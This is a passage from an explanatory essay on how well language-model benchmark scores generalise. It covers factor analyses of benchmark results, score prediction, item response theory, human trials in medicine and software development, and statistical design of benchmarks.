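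| Model | Algebra | Coding | History | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| B | 25 | 35 | 52 | 48 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 42 | 58 | 50 |
| D | 65 | 75 | 52 | 48 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 77 | 73 | 70 |

The correlation is 0.85 between algebra and coding, 0.88 between history and law, and 0.56 for every other pair. With a single general factor, the explanation has the same form as the equation for the personality test, but with whole tests in place of items:

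score = test average + loading × general factor + remainder

The remainder is whatever is specific to one test, including chance. A closely related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of the scores that captures the most variance. Here the weights are almost equal, so the combination is nearly the same as the average in the last column. It accounts for 75% of the variance. A second combination, which contrasts algebra and coding with history and law, accounts for another 19%.

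One general factor explains three quarters of the variation between these models, but model B's average of 40 is a poor guide to its 25 in algebra or its 52 in history. B and D have the same scores in history and law, although D's average is 20 points higher. The factor also doesn't measure how good the models are in absolute terms. If every model had scored 20 points lower in law, all the correlations would be the same.

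### One factor or several

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance: comprehension explained 33%, language modelling (predicting the next word) 31%, and reasoning 17%.

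A single factor could explain more than 33% of the variance, because Burnell and colleagues rotated the factors, a standard step that redistributes the variance so that each factor matches a recognisable group of tasks. The comprehension and reasoning factors also had a correlation of 0.51, so there may be something more general behind both. But models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, which would be hard to explain if all the tasks depended on one ability.

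The results are tentative because they come from only 29 language models, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. A more cautious statistical method produced much the same three factors, but one task, the questions from the LSAT, belonged to none of them. OpenAI had also given that exam to GPT-4.

A larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), found a stronger general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with the 40% to 50% that is typical for the general factor of intelligence in people. Ilić and Gignac had also expected to find four narrower abilities, taken from a theory of human intelligence, but a statistical model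 that included them gave impossible results, such as negative variances. They instead used a model with the general factor and one narrower factor for reading and knowledge.

The tests probably explain part of the difference from people. Nine of the 12 consisted of questions from MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Several were very long, which reduces the role of chance and so raises correlations. The average correlation for the six shortest tests was 0.63. Ilić and Gignac also dropped questions from some tests when high-scoring models were no more likely to get them right than low-scoring ones. They acknowledge that the range of tests was narrow, and they avoid calling the factor intelligence because the models may have done well through training on similar material rather than by solving new problems.

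### Predicting scores in advance

Any set of tests with strong positive correlations will produce a large first factor, so finding one is weak evidence for a general ability. Predicting results left out of the analysis is a stricter test, because the prediction can be wrong.

OpenAI made such a prediction for GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, the benchmark of short Python programs. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and assumed this relationship:

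−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is the amount of computation used in training, and OpenAI estimated the constants α and k from the smaller models. For example, if k is 0.1 and a small model solves each problem 14% of the time, the left-hand side is about 2. With 1,000 times as much computation, C^(−k) falls by half, so the left-hand side falls to about 1 and the predicted pass rate rises to 37%.

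OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This was an impressive forecast, but it extended a trend from smaller models to a larger one on the same problems. It shows that HumanEval scores rise regularly with computation, but it doesn't show that a model's score is a good predictor of how well it does other programming. Trends can also reverse. Earlier models did worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better.

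Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto tested whether scores on some benchmarks can predict scores on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proceeded in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 77 models on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM-8K and HumanEval.
2. They used principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to three numbers. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and all three for about 97%.
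3. For a new task, they fitted an S-shaped curve that related the three numbers to the score on that task, using only the weaker models.
4. They used the curve to predict the scores of the stronger models.

The predictions were accurate for tasks such as unscrambling words, at which models had seemed to improve suddenly once they reached a certain size. The same method used the results of much weaker models to predict GPT-4's overall scores on two collections of agentic tasks, in which a model has to take a series of actions. HumanEval was especially informative for these tasks. Ruan and colleagues also published some predictions in May 2024, which held up well on 20 models they collected by September.

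These results support the fourth step of generalisation more directly than OpenAI's forecast does, since GPT-4's answers to short questions helped predict its performance on a different kind of task. But the evidence on agentic tasks is thin. Ruan and colleagues held out only the top 10% of models on each collection, so they could check their predictions on very few models. They also predicted an average over many tasks, which reveals little about performance on any one of them. And the method needs other models' results on a new task, so it can't predict performance on a task that no model has been tested on.

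### Predicting success on a single question

An average score may not be enough for someone using a model for a particular task. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, for example, but this figure doesn't show which competition problems it would get wrong. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would succeed on each item. They had a language model rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The scales covered demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding what other people believe. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone has moved might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

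For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether the model would answer each item correctly, using these ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer was to guess. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random predictions would score 0.5, and so would predicting the model's average accuracy for every item.

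| Items to predict | Average result |
|---|---|
| From tasks used in training the program | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 |

Success on new tasks is therefore fairly predictable from what the tasks demand. On new benchmarks, the program still put one pair in four in the wrong order. Its accuracy there fell mainly for models designed to reason before answering, which have since become common. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is a lack of varied and very difficult items to learn from.

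The ratings also show why a benchmark's name can be misleading. A set of civil service exam questions designed to test logical reasoning also required considerable use of most of the other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time had too narrow a range of difficulty to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. An average of scores on such benchmarks mixes different abilities at different levels, and so does a general factor calculated from them.

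### Estimating ability from different questions

Models often take different tests, which makes their percentages hard to compare. Item response theory, which examiners use for people, addresses this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers together. A common version is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. That chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

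Suppose that a equals 1 for every item. One model gets 73% right on a test of easy items, with a difficulty of −1. Another gets 50% right on a test of hard items, with a difficulty of 2. According to the formula, their abilities are 0 and 2, so the second model is better despite its lower score. The formula predicts that it would get 95% on the easy test, while the first model would get only 12% on the hard one.

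Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this method to shorten tests. From the results of 102 models, they estimated how difficult each question was and how well it separated strong models from weak ones. They then chose each new question to be as informative as possible about the model taking the test, so stronger models received harder questions. They judged the results partly by whether a model's rank on one benchmark matched its rank on another meant to test the same ability. On MMLU, their method did better by this measure than randomly selecting 50 times as many questions.

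The method assumes that an item is equally difficult for every model of the same ability. Contamination breaks this assumption, since a model that has memorised a few hard questions will seem more able than it is. Differences in what models find hard also break it, like the differences between the chatbots and students who took the same chemistry test. Hofmann and colleagues also tried putting all six of their benchmarks on one ability scale. This worked less well than a separate scale for each, which suggests that a single general ability was too simple, at least for their purpose.

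### Is the common factor just model size?

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so a factor that looks like general ability could largely reflect size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters. In the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns investigated this with 4,395 models and 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult items from BIG-bench. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and size explained 47% of the variation in that factor.

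When Kearns then removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the agreement. But the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale, because two models of the same size may have had very different amounts of training.

Kearns also proposed an alternative model in which size influences several abilities, these abilities influence the scores, and each test has some error. It assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score instead of a straight line. In this model the dominant factor disappeared, and the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. But a version with the S-shaped relationship and no information about size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The dominant factor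 therefore seems to have disappeared because of the S-shaped relationship rather than size.

Kearns's other experiment hid one group of tasks at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the remaining 18 and predicted the top 20% of scores on the hidden group. These were the average squared errors, on the transformed scale that Kearns used:

| Basis of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
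| Kearns's model | 1.156 |
| Ruan and colleagues' method | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Kearns's model was more accurate than Ruan and colleagues' method on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant, and about 70% of that difference came from a single group, on temporal sequences. Scores on other tasks predicted the hidden scores far better than model size did, so the correlations between tasks reflect more than the number of parameters.

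### Models are not independent cases

Factor analysis treats models much like people in a psychological study, but many models are near copies of one another because developers often start from the same published model and train it a little further. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 by removing those that seemed too similar. Two less strict selections gave similar results, which suggests that duplicates did not create the general factor. The remaining models still share training texts and methods, so a model built differently might not fit the pattern.

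Comparing models from different years can also raise the correlation between benchmarks. In an invented example, one model from 2023 scores 20% in mathematics and 40% in writing, and another scores 40% and 20%. Two models from 2026 score 70% and 90%, and 90% and 70%. Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing, yet the correlation across all four is 0.72. Epoch AI similarly warns that, in its own figures, benchmarks with results from widely separated years show higher correlations, because models that are years apart differ on almost any task.

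A high correlation of this kind is still good evidence that newer models are better at tasks of all kinds, but much weaker evidence that the best current model for mathematics is also the best for writing.

### One index for frontier models

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the idea of a general factor into practice by combining 39 benchmarks into a single score, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says these benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of items. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several benchmarks, so it can compare models that have no test in common. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores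 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

A single dimension still dominates these results. After removing it, Epoch AI found a pattern in the remaining variation, which it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's models. Models with the same general score can therefore differ systematically. Epoch AI also notes that current models differ on some benchmarks that are highly correlated over the years, such as FrontierMath. One number is thus a good summary of progress since 2023, but a less complete description of how the best models of late 2026 differ.

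On such a scale, the step from 130 to 140 need not be the same increase in capability as the step from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay, compares the index to IQ, where the statistical model determines the size of a point. It adds that the index measures a tendency to score highly on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not identical to it. Epoch AI itself says that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

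Epoch AI provides a curve for each benchmark in the index that converts an index value into an expected score. A user can look up roughly how a model with a value of 150 should do on any of these benchmarks. The shopkeeper's stock list has no such curve, and drawing one would require testing a range of models on stock lists.

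## Trials of real use: do high scores carry over to work with people?

A curve for stock lists would predict how accurately a model reads them, but not whether the shopkeeper ends up with the right number of mangoes. That also depends on what the shopkeeper types and whether they understand and trust the answer. Measuring the result requires a trial in which people use the model. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to use the model or to work without it (the control group), so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. These trials test the fifth step of generalisation, to real use.

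### Chatbots as medical advisers to the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the knowledge models show on medical licensing exams reaches people who ask a chatbot for advice. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2026.

The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, the participant played a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

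The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before answering) or no chatbot. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the website of Britain's National Health Service. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. They collected 600 responses per group.

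| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

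The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of the control group named one. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action. Overall, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing.

The middle row of the table shows that performance fell in two steps. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 29 percentage points less often in conversation than alone, and participants named one at least 31 points less often than GPT-4o had mentioned one to them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information. One participant with symptoms of gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The second drop occurred because participants could not tell good suggestions from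 bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and participants' final lists were hardly more accurate, at 39%.

The models were also partly at fault. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, but a doctor would have asked about that. Licensing questions supply the relevant facts, so they don't test whether a candidate would ask for them.

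But the drop from about 95% to under 35% probably overstates the loss. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition, and participants named only 1.3 on average, so a model that gave a longer list had a better chance. Comparing the chosen courses of action is fairer because each answer had to give exactly one. On that measure, people using GPT-4o scored at least 20 points lower than GPT-4o alone, but for Llama 3 the difference was not statistically significant.

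Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. A model's score on the questions for a scenario was largely unrelated to its users' success on that scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users' success rate was below 20%. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o were not much better at predicting the results. They named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results did not predict which conditions real people would miss.

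This is good evidence that MedQA scores do not show where users will have trouble. It is weaker evidence about whether a model with a higher score would help people more, since the trial included only three models and some scenarios had few matching questions (six for tinnitus).

### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

GPT-4o was more helpful in a trial with trained users. Penda Health is a network of clinics in and around Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician makes all the decisions and can ignore a yellow signal, but has to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

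*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to receive the tool. A panel of 108 doctors then judged the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's other figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 55% to 48%.

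The tool read the clinicians' notes automatically, so they did not have to know what to ask, and their training helped them judge its advice. The Oxford participants had trouble with both tasks. But during the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's alerts left serious ones unresolved almost as often as the control group, for whom the tool ran invisibly. Penda adjusted the alerts, made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The benefit then grew, although the tool still used GPT-4o. If the trial had ended after a month, the model might have seemed to be of little use.

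OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis, and selected the doctors who judged the records. These doctors saw only the written records, so an assistant that reminds clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. The largest improvement, a 32% reduction in errors, was in taking the patient's history and examining the patient, where fuller notes are most likely to have this effect. When Penda telephoned patients later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

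A later trial at Penda made patients' health its main outcome. According to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), it enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant. Experts judged which patients had a treatment failure within 14 days. The medical news service epocrates reports rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, not a significant difference. Doctors who did not know which group a visit belonged to again rated the diagnoses more appropriate and the treatment plans sounder in the AI group.

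The two results are compatible, because most patients at such clinics recover within two weeks even if their treatment was not ideal. Failures were so rare that the trial could not detect a small benefit. If the groups were about equal in size and patients' outcomes were independent, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.6 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from 0.4 points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. A reduction of 0.4 points would prevent a fifth of all failures. The true margin is somewhat wider because the outcomes of patients who see the same clinician are related.

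An average over 14 days can also miss rare but important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician credits the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist confirmed. One case cannot show how often the tool helps. Together, the Penda studies support the claim that GPT-4o improved clinicians' recorded decisions, but they do not yet establish that it made patients healthier.

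### Programmers working on their own projects

In software, a trial can measure how long people take to finish their work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they already needed to do, and the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

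Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so someone going by those scores would not have predicted a slowdown.

In an earlier trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found the opposite. They gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI tools cut the time they needed by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The engineers all did the same assigned task, while Becker's developers chose tasks in code they knew extremely well. Someone who already knows which lines to change has less to gain from an assistant. The tools differed too, so the two trials don't show which difference mattered.

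METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had made refusing easier by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most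 time.

Asking developers directly avoids this problem, but the first trial showed how wrong their impressions can be. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants typically reported that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial's result.

Another approach is to count how much code people produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding assistants had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. Still, the calculation suggests that the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to work with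 2026 models.

### Would the project accept the code?

Automatic tests only partly check whether AI-written code is good. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they may reject a change that works but is hard to read or breaks something else.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis used the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, without knowing which changes came from people and which from models. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had accepted all of them years earlier.

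METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would accept a model's changes for 34% of the tasks, the model's adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human changes. The Wilson interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. If the true rate were 54%, the gap would shrink to about 16 points, which is still substantial.

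Some rejections concerned style or a project's conventions, but in others the change did not fix the problem or broke other code. METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after a maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the problems. Still, a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified did not mean that a project could use the model's first attempt at 60% of such tasks.

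The company Cognition designed its FrontierCode benchmark to include the maintainers' judgement in the scoring. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They also set conditions that a solution must meet to avoid rejection. A solution that fails any of these conditions scores zero, while one that meets them all earns points for qualities such as readability. Programs check some of the conditions and a language model judges others.

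One task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output was the same, so this solution would pass an ordinary test, but it did not meet the maintainer's conditions. If someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

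Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from more projects and stricter conditions. Some are about thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. The new version separates the models much more clearly:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
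| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

SWE-2 was less than 5 points behind the leader on the old version and more than 21 points behind on the new one. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The share of its solutions that met all the essential conditions must be at least that high, because an acceptable solution can lose points for style, so the score doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of them. It also doesn't show that Fable is worse than a human contributor, who might not score 100% either, since METR's maintainers turned down a third of the human changes.

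The FrontierCode benchmark is closer to real use than SWE-bench Verified, but no maintainer reads each solution, and the model cannot ask maintainers what they want or respond to their criticism.

### How far a trial's result carries

Trials with people have the same problem of generalisation as benchmarks, usually with fewer items. The 600 responses in each group of the Oxford trial came from only ten scenarios, and the main comparisons treated those scenarios as fixed. For a claim about medical advice in general, the sample size is closer to ten than to 600. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions and note that results might differ for rare ones. Their participants also only imagined the symptoms, so they may have taken less care than someone in pain, or thought more clearly.

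The other trials are narrow in different ways. Penda had its own electronic record system and years of experience with automated reminders, and a clinic without these might not be able to make GPT-4o useful. METR's first trial covered 16 developers, and its review covered four maintainers. Averaging such trials would not give the effect of "AI at work", because the workplaces are not a random sample of all workplaces.

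Trials are also slow compared with model development. The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, and the journal version appeared in 2026. The second Penda trial ended in July 2025, and its results came out a year later. Both trials tested GPT-4o, and newer models may ask patients better questions. The results are therefore out of date as estimates of how well current models can help people, although patients presumably still leave out symptoms they don't know are important.

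Repeating a trial with each new model gets harder as models improve because people who rely on AI are reluctant to work without it in a control group. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which every developer gets the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the work where AI helps most, but the researchers would then choose the tasks, as benchmark designers do.

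## How benchmarks are built and reported, and designs that would support wider claims

Few benchmark designers choose items in a way that lets a score generalize to a wider population of items. The best evidence for this is Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language model benchmarks.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

The team started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those and kept 522, from which 29 specialists selected 445 for the review. In a check on 50 papers, the automatic screening wrongly dropped one of the nine that people would have kept.

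| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define the ability they are meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Choose at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Choose all items at random | 7.0% |
| Rely partly on convenience sampling | 27.0% |
| Rely wholly on convenience sampling | 12.3% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

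Convenience sampling means taking items from whatever dataset is easy to get. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 27.0% includes the 12.3%, so the total is between 27% and 39%. More than half of the benchmarks used at least some targeted sampling, in which designers define a range of tasks and pick items to cover it. That can produce a balanced benchmark, but the standard margin of error assumes random sampling, and about five in six benchmarks used none.

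These percentages are rough. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.52 across all questions, but only 0.31 on whether a paper offered evidence of validity and 0.12 on how the items were sampled. Some papers may describe their sampling too vaguely for even experts to classify. Random sampling is probably uncommon, but the true figure could easily differ from 17% by several points.

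The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and everything since 2024. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) looked at ten prominent benchmarks and found none that reported how much of the variation in scores came from prompt wording. Several, including the 89-task Terminal-Bench 2.0, give intervals that reflect only reruns of the same items. Terminal-Bench's published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. When Messing recalculated the intervals to allow for the choice of tasks and of harness (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

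### Defining the ability and the range of tasks

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist for benchmark designers. Designers should define the ability precisely, say which aspects the benchmark leaves out, and measure the parts separately if the ability has several. They should then describe the whole range of tasks that the items represent and sample from it at random, either overall or within each kind of task. Bean and colleagues also recommend including reworded versions of items, because models are known to be sensitive to wording. In their view, a small benchmark with good sampling can support a claim better than a large one without it.

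Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math problems that its creators described as useful for probing informal reasoning. The creators attributed the problems' difficulty to a mix of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would have rated how much of each skill a problem requires and added reworded questions. They judge GSM-8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics but find its connection to logical reasoning unclear.

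The checklist doesn't include the number of items or wordings a designer needs. That number depends on how much the choice of each affects the scores, which a tester can measure.

### Generalizability theory

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to separate the sources of error in a measurement. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains it with a writing test in which people write essays on several topics and several raters mark them. A low mark may reflect a weak writer, a hard topic, a harsh rater, or a combination, such as a good writer and a topic they know little about.

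In a test of language models, the models take the place of the writers and the items take the place of the topics. If the tester gives every model every item in every wording, each score is a sum:

score = overall average + model + item + wording + model×item + model×wording + item×wording + remainder

The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. The model×item term is large if different items are hard for different models. The model×wording term is large if a wording helps some models more than others. For example, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" helped one Flan-T5 model and hurt another. The remainder includes chance. If people or AI models grade the answers, there are also terms for graders, including a model×grader term that is large if graders disagree about which models are better.

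Each term has a variance component, written V below, which the tester estimates from the scores. To find the error in one model's average score, divide each component by the number of items, wordings or both that the average covers. With n_i items and n_w wordings, this gives:

error variance = (V_item + V_model×item) / n_i + (V_wording + V_model×wording) / n_w + (V_item×wording + V_remainder) / (n_i × n_w)

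The standard error is the square root of the error variance. When two models answer the same items in the same wordings, the variance components for items, wordings and item×wording cancel in the comparison, but the interactions with the model remain.

### Why more items don't make up for a single wording

The middle part of the formula doesn't contain the number of items. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each answer scores 0 or 1 and a pilot study gives these components:

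- item and model×item together: 0.11
- wording and model×wording together: 0.0025
- item×wording and remainder together: 0.1175

The wording components look negligible, at about 1% of the total. The table compares the resulting standard errors with those from the usual formula, which ignores wording.

| Items | Wordings | Answers needed | Usual standard error | Standard error including wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
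| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.8 points | 6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 5.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.1 points | 1.9 points |

With one wording, the standard error can't fall below √0.0025, or 5 points, however many items the test has. A tester who used 10,000 items would report a margin of error of about 1 point, but a claim that covers other wordings needs a margin of about 10 points. Asking 1,000 items in ten wordings each would also take 10,000 answers, and it would cut the standard error from 5.0 points to 1.9.

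Adding items can make a reported interval less trustworthy. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers is better, using AI graders in place of the voters. With one grader and one wording of the grading instructions, the usual 95% intervals performed reasonably well for 100 comparisons, but for 2,000 they contained the average over all the graders and wordings only 78% of the time.

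Whether a test needs more wordings or more questions depends on how much each makes scores vary. When Messing gave three models 200 MMLU questions in four wordings, average accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% between wordings, while the questions differed greatly in difficulty. The best plan was to use all the questions first, then add wordings. Reruns may matter more on some tasks than others. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes two tasks on which models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent across reruns of the same question but did much better on some questions than others. When judging whether arguments were valid, they were less consistent across reruns, and the questions differed less in difficulty.

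*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects of wording by including typing errors, stray characters and irrelevant additions. For some models, such changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether answers were right. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful typing or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, whereas the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 9.3 and 5.7 points, respectively. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the variance they attribute to wording is chance. Still, a tester who samples only tidy paraphrases may greatly underestimate how much wording affects accuracy for people who type carelessly.

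### A measured limit for AI graders

Exact matching can't score an essay or a piece of advice, so many benchmarks use a language model as the grader. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applied generalizability theory to this practice. The study tested 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on questions from several benchmarks. Nine AI graders scored each answer three times from 0 to 5, producing about 350,000 judgments.

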